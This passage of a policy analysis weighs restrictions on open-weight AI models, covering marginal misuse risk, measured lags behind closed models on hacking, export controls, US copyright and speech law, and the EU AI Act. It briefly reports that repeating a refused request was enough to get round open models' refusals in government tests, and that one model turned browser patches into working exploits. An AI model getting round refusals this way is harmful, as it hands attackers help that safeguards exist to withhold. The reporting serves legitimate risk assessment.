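The effect of a restriction on investment also depends on why companies publish weights. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026), a study funded by a research centre at the University of Florida, uses data from Hugging Face to estimate the costs and benefits of openness to developers. It found that the immediate benefits covered less than half of the immediate costs. The study suggests that companies publish anyway because they benefit in the longer term. Other people adapt the model and build applications on it, and the developer learns from their work and makes a better model next time. If this is right, a ban on publishing weights would remove one incentive to invest in models, at least for companies that rely on outsiders in this way.

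Jamison and Yu call their estimates preliminary, and they had to assume some features of the costs. They also summarise three studies from 2025 that stress other motives. Leisten found that publishing a model can be profitable if the developer earns enough from related services, such as hosting. Azoulay and colleagues argued that such complementary assets matter more when a company cannot easily stop others from copying its technology. Habibi found that the incentive to publish may weaken as a model approaches the frontier.

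Habibi's result fits the behaviour of Meta, which published the weights of its Llama models for years but released Muse Spark in April 2026 without them. The result suggests that a ban on publishing the weights of only the most capable models would change little for companies at the frontier, which tend to keep their weights private anyway. The ban would mainly affect challengers that publish weights to win users, and people who were waiting for those models.

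Xu and colleagues use a theoretical model to examine how openness and prices affect each other. A developer sets a fee for its AI model and decides how open to make it. Another company then adapts the AI model for its customers, and later a rival appears. Openness makes the developer's model cheaper to adapt, but it also makes switching to the rival easier. The experience the company gains with the developer's model gives it a reason to stay.

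If this experience matters little, the developer makes the model fully open, charges a high fee and accepts that the customer will leave. If it matters more, the developer keeps the fee high and makes the model less open so that leaving is harder. If it matters a great deal, the developer charges a low fee and makes the model fairly open, because a customer who has learned to use it well will probably stay.

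A law that required full openness could backfire in this last case. The rival would become so attractive that the developer couldn't keep its customer, so the developer would give up the low fee and charge as much as it could at the start. The customer might then do less with the model than before. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap", though the trap can disappear if experience with one model is useful with another.

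Their analysis concerns compulsory openness, so it does not predict what a ban would do. But it does show that it can be misleading to assume developers will leave their prices alone when the law changes, and the estimate of $350 million to $1.23 billion makes that assumption. A closed company that no longer competed with open models could raise its fee. It might also keep the fee low for a few years while customers built their products around its model, and raise it once leaving was hard. An estimate made soon after a ban would then miss much of the cost.

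## How much misuse a restriction would prevent

The benefit of a restriction, like its cost, depends on substitutes. If a criminal could do nearly as much damage with last year's model, or with an equally good one from another country, the restriction prevents little harm, however dangerous the restricted model is. When attackers have a good substitute, e is small in the rule that compares the harm prevented (eH) with the value lost (cB).

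### Marginal risk

Suppose attackers already do 80 units of damage a year and a new open-weight model would raise this to 100. The model's marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds, is 20 units a year, and restricting the model can't prevent more than that. If a foreign developer publishes an equally capable model after six months, the restriction prevents only 10 units in total, because attackers can then use the foreign model instead. Legitimate users can also switch if the law allows it. If it doesn't, the restriction continues to burden them without preventing any further harm.

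Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this idea into a procedure, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises in six steps. Suppose the concern is that a model will help thieves break into company networks. An analyst first specifies who the thieves are and how they would use the model. The analyst then estimates how many break-ins happen without open models and how well existing defences cope with them. After that, the analyst gathers evidence of what the open weights would add, assesses how hard it would be to defend against the addition, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

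In early 2024, when models were far weaker, Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to existing research and found that research insufficient to establish the marginal risk of misuses such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. Studies had often reached different conclusions because they covered different steps of the framework and made different assumptions. Several organisations now measure how well models can hack and how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones, but estimates of how much crime the models cause are still largely guesswork.

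### How far open models trail closed ones

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the British government's AI Security Institute, compared models' hacking ability on 70 short tasks. The tasks ranged from ones that a data analyst might manage to ones that call for ten years' experience in security, and each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, whose weights the Chinese company Z.ai published in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February.

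AISI also tested how well the models could attack simulated company networks from beginning to end. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released just under seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks, and no staff or software defends them. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

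The research group Epoch AI combines several hacking tests into one index. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was the best open-weight model in October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that it scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the best closed models had reached 171. They warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

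*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) comp
ares models on general ability. It takes the best open-weight model's score on a general index and finds the day a publicly available closed model first matched it. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a closed model had reached its score 93 days earlier.

| Estimate | What the models did | Best open-weight model | Lag |
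|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Several hacking tests | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General tests | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

Some of the variation comes from the choice of starting date. AISI counted from one release to another, while Epoch AI counted back from October, about two months after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's larger figure therefore does not show that the gap in hacking had widened. AISI's figures suggest that it had narrowed, since the lag AISI measured through most of 2025 was six to ten months. By Raschka's measure, the lag was only 64 days when the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November, and it grows daily until somebody publishes a better open-weight model.

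The estimated gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on public ones but eight to ten months behind on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for tests they have seen. All these estimates leave out unreleased closed models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

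The delay that a restriction would cause differs from these lags because it depends on which other models criminals could download. The best American open-weight model in December 2026, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, almost twice as far as the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. A law that stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo would have prevented very little misuse, because criminals could have downloaded Kimi instead. A law that stopped an American company from publishing its best closed model would prevent more. It would keep that level of ability from criminals for about three months, or somewhat longer for hacking, if open-weight developers kept catching up at the same rate.

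### What a few months are worth

AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks models could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, with a lag of four to seven months, the best closed models can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open ones can. Later models have exceeded that trend, so the difference may now be larger.

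Whether this is enough time depends on how fast defenders work. In Commey's model of the race, a head start succeeds only if defenders finish before attackers get an equivalent model and before the weights become public. Under the model's baseline assumptions, a four-month head start would succeed slightly less than half the time, and a seven-month head start a little over 60 per cent of the time.

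Finding a flaw early helps only if people install the fix. Developers of open-source software often publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users, which shows attackers where the flaw was. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. A large bank can use a head start to find its own flaws and speed up its updates, but a small clinic that updates its computers twice a year gains much less.

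An open-weight model may have some marginal risk even if it is no better than a closed one. Price is a small part of this. A long attack on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with a closed model and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and neither sum would deter a thief. It matters more that nobody can refuse the thief's requests or close the thief's account when the model is open-weight. AISI found that safeguards hardly impeded its tests of open-weight models, and that repeating a refused request was enough to get round the few refusals it met. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks.

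### Whom each restriction stops

A procurement ban may protect government agencies from a faulty model, but it prevents almost no misuse because it does not limit thieves' and terrorists' access to the model.

A ban on business use has much the same weakness. When American officials were reportedly considering such a ban for Chinese models in July 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected that bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. An article in Tech Policy Press argues for banning models that fail a safety review, but it quotes a similar objection from the reporter Tony Peng, who says that bad actors abroad would simply download the weights. The article compares this objection to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns.

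Like a gun law, a restriction on model weights may stop careless or half-hearted criminals even if determined ones can evade it. But somebody has to manufacture and sell each gun, so a fall in legal sales can eventually make guns scarcer for criminals too. Model weights are a file that anyone with a copy can duplicate, so they don't become scarcer when law-abiding companies stop downloading them.

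Banning companies from hosting a model would stop some criminals, since few people own the hardware that the largest models need. But the effect would fade. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer's graphics chip match frontier performance within a year. The ban could also make misuse harder to detect. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that the companies providing access to models are often best placed to deal with misuse. Requiring hosting companies to watch for attacks might therefore prevent more harm than a ban, and it would restrict legitimate users less.

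Testing before release and bans on publication also affect criminals, who cannot download weights that were never posted. Such rules need to bind developers in every country that can produce a comparable model. At present that means China above all, and its plans are unclear. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported in July that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on AI technology, including open-weight models. A week earlier, President Xi Jinping had called for openness and sharing in AI, which some observers took as a decision to keep publishing. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi next called for security and control in the same speech, and thinks the government has not yet settled how to balance these with openness.

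Chinese developers sometimes restrict access to their models without an international agreement. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, in controlled environments. But the weights were public by the autumn, so the restriction caused a short delay at most. Amodei thinks limited cooperation with China against biological weapons may be possible because it would serve China's interest too. An agreement on hacking would probably be harder to reach, since governments hack foreign networks themselves but have much less use for an engineered epidemic.

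### Where export controls can still work

Khawam, who used to advise the State Department on export controls, according to Just Security, thinks these controls can still work at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is useful only if it is something that people need to build or run a dangerous model and that a government can withhold, which rules out downloads of public files.

Amodei would rather restrict the supply of advanced chips. He argues that China makes too few of its own to build more powerful models than American companies can, and he wants the government to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and act against smuggling. His main concern is the military power of authoritarian governments, but he also expects this to reduce misuse indirectly, by making it harder for Chinese developers to train models that American law cannot reach. Chip controls don't stop anyone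 from using weights that are already public. They harm legitimate users later, by making future Chinese models worse than they would otherwise be.

Access to closed models could be another chokepoint, since competitors can train their own models on a closed model's answers, a technique called distillation. Amodei believes that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. If so, curbing it would lengthen the period before an equivalent open-weight model appears. An article in Just Security also calls for government action, partly to keep frontier capabilities from the Chinese military. But according to an article in War on the Rocks, every AI laboratory uses distillation, and a ban would be impossible to enforce by technical means.

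Critics doubt that denial works at all. An article in Lawfare calls it a fallacy that the United States can stay ahead by withholding technology from its rivals. Raschka's figures lend this some support. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind the closed frontier when it came out in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November. The gap shrank even though the United States restricted chip sales to China throughout this period. It might have shrunk faster without the restrictions, though, and Amodei can reply that smuggling prevented a fair test of them.

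### Attack and defence in computing

The analysis so far assumes that open models do some net harm by helping attackers. They also help defenders inspect and repair systems, as they helped Hugging Face's staff after the July 2026 break-in. If they helped defenders more than attackers, restricting them would increase total harm and e would be negative.

There is some measured evidence that defenders benefit. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai published a list of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux operating system. Z.ai's tests also suggest that GLM-5.3 is better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. It scored 84.5 per cent on a benchmark for finding known flaws, just ahead of Anthropic's closed model Mythos 5 at 83.8 per cent, but 54.4 per cent on a benchmark for building attacks, against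 78.0 per cent for Mythos 5. This pattern favours defence to some extent, because defenders mainly need to find a flaw to repair it, while an attacker also has to turn it into a working attack, but the pattern could easily disappear in the next model.

Hackers used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to researchers at the company Dream cited by Axios. Epoch AI's experiment with Firefox shows that an open-weight model can do some of the work of an attack cheaply. The experiment did not measure how often criminals succeed, and a criminal would still have had to lure people to a malicious website.

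In the autumn of 2026 the release of GLM-5.3 became a rough test of the competing forecasts. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, recalls that in April the podcast host Rob Wiblin had predicted "an actual disaster" if Anthropic's Claude Mythos fell into the wrong hands. Lambert judged that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold of ability. More than a month after its weights came out, he wrote that there was little public sign that much had changed. (On Epoch AI's index it was still a little below Mythos Preview, at 160 against 165.)

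Within weeks there was a rush of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software, which people called "Black October". Lambert still largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it. He now expects a turbulent and expensive change in how the industry maintains software, though he thinks people will muddle through.

Black October is hard to interpret. A disclosed flaw is one that somebody has reported, often so that others can repair it, and the number of disclosures does not show whether people, closed models or open models found the flaws. Nobody seems to have measured how many break-ins open-weight models have caused or prevented. Without that measurement, the evidence supports a moderate view better than either extreme. Publishing a model that can hack well did not cause an immediate catastrophe, but defenders now have more flaws to repair and less time to repair them.

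### Biology

Amodei reads July's open letter in support of open weights as claiming that broad access to capabilities necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and he disputes this. His main example is biology, where a sufficiently capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials. Defending a population, however, takes years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines.

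If Amodei is right, a delay helps much less in biology than in computing. Four to seven months is long enough to fix a lot of software but not to develop a vaccine and supply it to a whole population. To be much use, a restriction would have to last for years, or governments would have to use the delay for measures that work against many diseases, such as better ventilation and stocks of masks.

The evidence on biological misuse concerns models' knowledge. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models outperform experts with doctorates at writing laboratory protocols and working out why experiments have failed. In SaferAI's test, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on both biology and hacking tasks. Neither result measures how much a model raises the chance of an attack, which also requires materials, equipment and some manual skill. Evidence that open models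 speed up defence against epidemics is equally scarce. The data on hacking is better, but it cannot fill these gaps because AISI warns against using its hacking measurements to draw conclusions about other abilities.

A very small change in the chance of an epidemic could decide whether a restriction is worthwhile. Suppose that a ban on open weights costs American businesses $4 billion a year, slightly above the top of the rough range for higher bills in 2026, and that an engineered epidemic would do $10 trillion of damage, a purely illustrative figure. Ignoring losses that prices don't reflect, the ban would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of such an epidemic by one in 2,500. No existing test of a model can detect a difference that small, so people who see the same test results can reasonably disagree about the ban.

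## How the law takes account of legitimate uses

When some customers use a product to break the law, somebody may ask a court to hold the seller responsible or stop the sales. Judges and legislators have developed several tests for such cases, and most depend on what else the product is good for. They wrote these tests for video recorders, DVD software and exports, so applying them to model weights takes some guesswork.

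### The video recorder

In the 1970s Sony began selling the Betamax, a machine that recorded television programmes at home. Universal and Disney, which owned the copyright in some of those programmes, sued Sony for contributory infringement, that is, for helping its customers to copy illegally. The Supreme Court ruled for Sony in 1984, by five votes to four.

In *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.*, the U.S. Supreme Court borrowed a rule from patent law because the copyright statute did not mention contributory infringement. Under that rule, a person who sells a part made especially for a patented machine can be liable if the buyer infringes the patent, but the rule exempts sellers of a "staple article", an ordinary product with substantial lawful uses. If those sellers were liable, the patent's owner would in effect control every sale of the product, including sales to people who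 had never infringed anything. The rule also protects sellers of copying equipment if the equipment is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses".

The Court decided the case on a single use of the Betamax, recording a programme to watch it later, and did not count the machine's uses or work out what proportion of home recording was legal. Many broadcasters did not object to such recording, and the Court held that it was lawful at home even when they did. The two studios' programmes made up well under 10 per cent of what was on television, so a victory for them would also have affected the producers and viewers of the rest.

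*Sony* requires only that a product be capable of one substantial noninfringing use, so a cotton gin, with its single valuable purpose, would pass as easily as a general-purpose model. A product with many uses is still more likely to have at least one that a court considers substantial. Because the product need only be "capable" of such a use, a seller of a new technology can also rely on uses that customers have hardly begun to make.

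The protection does not cover a seller who encourages infringement. In *Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court held a distributor of file-sharing software liable because it had promoted illegal copying, for instance by marketing its program to users of Napster, an earlier service known for such copying. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) describes a case about Cox, an internet provider that kept serving customers after repeated warnings that they were downloading music illegally. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion, but the Supreme Court threw out the verdict in March 2026. It held that a company is liable only if it induced the infringement or tailored its service to it, not merely because it knew that some customers would infringe.

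The Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to make it harder to sue AI companies over what their users copy. Two justices agreed that Cox should win but objected that the majority had narrowed liability without a good explanation. At least in copyright law, having many legitimate uses now protects a product better than before.

### Tools for breaking digital locks

Congress took a different approach to software that breaks the encryption on films and music. A 1998 law, which the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 12* reproduces, prohibits supplying any technology that meets one of these descriptions:

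1. Its makers designed or produced it primarily to circumvent a digital lock.
2. It has "only limited commercially significant purpose or use" apart from circumvention.
3. The supplier markets it for circumvention.

The second description seems to be *Sony* in reverse, but it doesn't count legitimate uses that involve breaking a lock. Someone who decrypts a film to quote a few seconds in a review may be using the film lawfully, but is still circumventing the lock. That use doesn't help make the tool legal, because the tool needs some significant purpose other than breaking locks.

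In *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes* (2000), eight film studios sued the publishers of a hacker magazine's website for posting DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs. The judge, Lewis Kaplan, accepted that a tool could be lawful under *Sony* and still be illegal under the 1998 law, and that people without technical skills would lose their means of lawfully using encrypted films. He wrote that Congress had considered that loss and that it was not for a court to reverse its decision.

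The defendants had urged other people to post copies of DeCSS and then linked to those copies. Kaplan ruled that the links amounted to supplying the program, and in *Corley* (2001) the appeals court upheld the order against both posting it and knowingly linking to it. A ban on publishing weights would face the same problem of copies on other sites. A court could treat a repository that deliberately directed people to banned weights much as the courts treated the defendants, but punishing someone who linked to a general technology site where the weights were also available would be harder to justify.

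The 1998 law has exceptions for encryption research, security testing and making programs work together. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can also exempt users of particular kinds of work if the ban on circumvention hinders lawful uses. But these periodic exemptions cover only the act of breaking a digital lock, not the supply of tools for doing it, so a teacher may be allowed to decrypt a film but have no legal way to get the software. A similar exemption from a ban on publishing model weights would be of little use to a hospital, because nobody would be allowed to give it the model.

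### Weights and weapons under both tests

Suppose that legislators copied the two tests, replacing "infringement" and "circumvention" with "serious harm". The results might look like this.

| Item | Does it have a substantial lawful use? | Does it have only limited uses apart from harm? |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose weights | Yes | No |
| Design for a nuclear warhead | Hardly any outside the state | Yes |
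| File for printing a gun | Yes, where people may legally make their own guns | Depends on whether making a gun counts as harm |
| Model fine-tuned and advertised for breaking into networks | Perhaps, for security testing | Probably, and the advertising alone would be enough to ban it |

Both tests clearly distinguish general-purpose weights from a warhead design, as expected from the argument from breadth. They are less useful for the gun file, because the result there depends on what the law already allows people to do with guns.

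The 1998 law covers any "component, or part thereof", so a court could examine part of a product separately. This might also matter for models with removable modules. If a model's knowledge of virology were in a module that its developer could delete, the module might fail the test while the rest of the model passed. Vaccine researchers could reply that the module has a significant purpose of its own. In an ordinary model, the same knowledge is spread through the weights, so a court would have no separate part to ban.

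Both tests check for signs that the value of the legitimate uses (B in the decision rule) is large, but they ignore the expected harm (H), however severe it is. This is tolerable in copyright law, where the harm is mostly lost income and courts can award damages. But a general-purpose model that could help someone start an epidemic would pass both tests. Legislators worried about that kind of harm would be unwise to copy either one.

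*Sony* also does not prevent Congress from banning a useful product. The Court was filling a gap in a statute, and Congress can fill it differently, as it did in 1998.

### The Export Control Reform Act

American export law requires officials to consider more than whether a product has legitimate uses. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the President must lead a regular process to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and that certain existing controls do not already cover. According to the text on FindLaw, officials must consider how these technologies are developing in foreign countries, how controls may affect their development in the United States, and how well the controls would limit their spread abroad. Officials must also let the public comment.

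Foreign companies have more reasons to develop a technology with customers in every industry than one that only armies want. Foreign development already counts against controls on open weights, since the best open-weight models are Chinese. It counts less strongly against controls on the best closed models, which are still ahead.

The breadth of a model's uses matters most for the effect of controls on American development. A company that sells a general-purpose model abroad can earn money from banks, hospitals and film studios and spend it on the next model. Requiring an export licence puts much of this income at risk. A laboratory that designs warheads has no such income to lose, because its only customer is its own government. However, the Act mentions only the *development* of the technology in the United States, so officials could follow it exactly and still miss most of the value lost.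 The harm to a Brazilian hospital that lost access to a model would not count, and nor would the higher bills of an American translator.

Effectiveness corresponds roughly to e, the share of harm that a restriction prevents. Breadth affects it indirectly, because a model that many companies want to run on their own machines will be stored in many places from which someone could copy it. Closed weights are easier to control because they may be on the servers of only one or two companies.

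Once officials have identified a technology, the Commerce Department decides how strictly to control it. At this stage it has to consider the potential end uses and end users, so it can take hospitals and translators into account. With some exceptions, the department must at least require a licence for exports to countries under an American embargo. It does not have to require one when a company sells a finished product that it generally makes available to its customers, a rule similar to the mass-market exemption for encryption.

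Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, treats the three considerations as a test and argues that many controls on AI software would fail it. In Cremean's account, agencies have declined to impose substantial controls on software because such controls would be ineffective. That may be part of the reason, but the agencies were slow with the whole programme. Rafaelof (2021), in *Unfinished Business*, a report for the commission that advises Congress on relations with China, found that listing the technologies had been significantly delayed and that it was unclear how officials would choose them. If the agencies had not settled how to choose, they may not yet have considered AI software.

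The considerations are also weak protection for a company that wants to fight a control in court. Officials only have to take them into account, and can decide that national security matters more. Cremean finds that courts tend to uphold the government's export decisions, and the Act exempts most of those decisions from the usual statute on judicial review. A developer whose model has many legitimate uses can raise them with the Commerce Department, but they probably won't win it a lawsuit.

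### What the encryption cases decided

The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, could offer much stronger protection because courts can strike down laws that violate it. Supporters of open weights often cite two encryption cases from the 1990s, and sometimes overstate what the courts decided.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused him permission to publish the program or a paper describing it. Bernstein sued and won. An appeals court agreed in 1999 that his source code was speech, because cryptographers use code to explain their ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. The court said it was not deciding whether object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, is also speech.

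The appeals court's opinion in Bernstein's case has no legal force. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) explains that the court agreed to rehear the case with more judges and withdrew the opinion. The government then settled and let Bernstein post his work, so the larger group of judges never ruled.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but not that the export controls were unconstitutional. *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes* points out that the judges also recognised that code does things as well as expressing ideas, and sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether the controls were justified. The government had already relaxed its encryption rules by then. In *Corley*, the court also treated code as speech, but the defendants still lost.

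These cases establish that the government must consider free speech when it regulates source code. None of them left in place a binding ruling that an export control on code was unconstitutional, and none concerned model weights.

### Whether weights are speech

Rozenshtein thinks that publishing weights is generally not protected speech. A programmer can read source code, but even an expert cannot tell what billions of numbers mean without running the model or analysing it with a computer. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) also concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Vagle, writing in October 2026, considers the matter unclear.

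A model's breadth makes it harder for its developer to claim that it expresses the developer's own ideas. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a video game may convey a particular story from its makers, whereas a general-purpose model can say "essentially everything", including things its makers don't know or believe. For example, ChatGPT can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, which OpenAI's engineers probably know nothing about. By this argument, a small model trained to write poems in a particular style would be easier to defend as its maker's expression than a frontier model.

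Another article in Lawfare takes nearly the opposite view, describing language models as models of expressive activity and therefore as "pure speech", though it acknowledges that this is contestable. If a court agreed, it could apply strict scrutiny, a test that few laws survive. The government would have to show that the restriction serves a compelling interest in the least restrictive way.

Users may have a stronger First Amendment claim against restrictions on weights than developers do. People use models to write, read and research, which are all protected, and a general-purpose model helps with more of this than a narrow one. Rozenshtein accepts that a restriction on weights might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model, just as the government could not ban the sale of a video game. But most users use models through a closed service and never need the weights. The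 strength of a user's claim therefore depends, like the economic loss, on whether the user has a good substitute. A newspaper that must keep its sources' documents on its own computers has a stronger case than a novelist who could use a closed model.

This legal measure of breadth also includes fewer uses than the economic one. For example, reading builders' invoices and designing proteins may be very valuable, but they have little to do with free speech.

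### Burdening more than necessary

If a court decided that weights deserve some protection, it would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, which is less demanding than strict scrutiny. Kaplan used it for DeCSS because Congress had banned the program for what it did to DVDs, regardless of the ideas its code expressed. He compared the ban with laws against possessing burglars' tools. Under intermediate scrutiny, a restriction must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and it cannot burden substantially more speech than necessary, though the government does not have to choose the least restrictive method.

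The range of a model's legitimate uses could affect whether a court upholds a restriction on its weights. To keep terrorists from getting help with biological weapons, a government could ban the publication of all weights above a certain size, or it could ban the publication of any model that a specified test shows to give substantial help with making a pathogen. The first rule would also take open weights away from historians, programmers and newspapers. A court could reasonably find that it burdens far more than it needs to, especially if the government could have adopted the second. This unnecessary burden grows with the number of legitimate uses the banned models have.

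The pathogen rule would still stop the whole model from being published if the developer could not remove the dangerous ability. Lawfare's article on safety laws, which defends a Californian bill of 2024 with a similar rule, argues that this would not make it unconstitutional. It gives the example of a ban on outdoor fires during a drought, which can prevent protesters from burning effigies for a time without violating their rights. The article does set limits. A state could not reject developers' safety certificates without reading them, or deliberately set a standard that no model could meet. (The governor vetoed the bill, so no court considered it.)

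The government would also have to show that a restriction achieves something. If criminals could download an equally capable foreign model, a developer could argue that the law burdened Americans' speech for very little benefit. Kaplan was not much troubled by this kind of argument. Anyone who received DeCSS could send perfect copies to others, and he treated its rapid spread as a reason to act against the people distributing it. A court could apply the same reasoning to weights that have not yet been published, but that reasoning is weak when the model is already available in the rest of the world.

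A licensing scheme raises a further difficulty because officials would decide in advance what people may publish. Courts are especially suspicious of this when speech is involved, since an official can suppress something simply by delaying. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* says that if the First Amendment applies, a licensing law needs clear standards, prompt decisions and a right to go to court. Vagle's proposal to include such protections from the start makes sense however the courts rule, because developers would benefit from clear standards and prompt decisions even if weights turned out not to be speech. A strict deadline is the most burdensome of these protections for a government that is unsure how dangerous a model is, because it may have to decide before the tests are finished.

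### The European Union's opposite use of breadth

In most of these American tests, a wide range of legitimate uses counts against a restriction, but under the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, it is a reason to impose duties. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many different products. The definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research or prototyping before release.

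Generality is hard to measure, so the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use a rough test. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, text-to-image output or text-to-video output. A model that only transcribes speech does not count, even if its training passed that threshold, because its range of tasks is too narrow.

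The Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open models are excused from the first two duties. To qualify, they must release the model under a free licence that lets people use, change and redistribute it, and publish the weights along with information about the architecture and how to use the model. This exemption does little harm, since other companies can already examine much of an open model for themselves.

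The exemption ends when a model presents "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities that create this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American export rule of January 2025. Developers can argue that their model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, and may consider factors such as how many tasks a model can do and how many people use it. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the European Union have access to it. An American company might cite the same figure as evidence that its model deserves an exemption.

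Developers of models with systemic risk have to test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. Developers who publish their weights have the same duties, although reporting incidents is difficult for a developer that cannot see how people use its model.

| Date in the Act as adopted | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of new general-purpose models |
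| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce them, including by fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before August 2025 |

There is a good reason for the European approach. If thousands of companies build on one model, a fault in it can affect all of their products at once, and nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong. The Act mostly requires paperwork and testing, which leave the legitimate uses available. In the decision rule, c is therefore small, so even a modest reduction in harm could justify the duties. The duties could still discourage a small developer from publishing a large model. A startup that fine-tunes one is less likely to be affected, since under the Commission's guidelines it normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third as much computation as the original training.

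### Which restrictions could survive

A procurement ban is probably the hardest restriction to challenge under American law, because a government has wide freedom to decide what it buys. Controls on exporting closed weights are also fairly hard to challenge, because the Act of 2018 gives officials plenty of discretion and foreigners abroad generally have no rights under the First Amendment. The controls become easier to challenge if they also stop Americans from using a model.

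It is harder to predict whether courts would uphold a ban on hosting Chinese models. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that banned TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it, even though the app had about 170 million American users. Wide legitimate use was evidently not enough to protect the app from the ban. But the Court relied on the risk that China would collect data about those users, and a downloaded model running on an American company's server need not send anything to China. The government would need a different justification, such as evidence of hidden flaws in the models.

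Rules that require tests before release should survive in court if the tests concern specific dangers and a developer has a real chance of passing. A general ban on publishing capable weights would be most vulnerable for its breadth, since opponents could point to all the users who pose no danger and to narrower rules Congress might have adopted. Even this ban could survive if the courts decided that weights are not speech and that users have adequate substitutes. The government would then need only a rational reason for the ban, and preventing epidemics or attacks on computer networks would easily qualify.

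## The June 2026 export order on two AI models

The US Commerce Department issued an export control order requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either of two general-purpose models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so on 12 June 2026 it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), the US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a widely used commercial model.

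### From release to shutdown

Anthropic had released both models three days earlier. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the general public. Its classifiers blocked requests that looked like hacking, and Anthropic deliberately set them to block many harmless requests as well.

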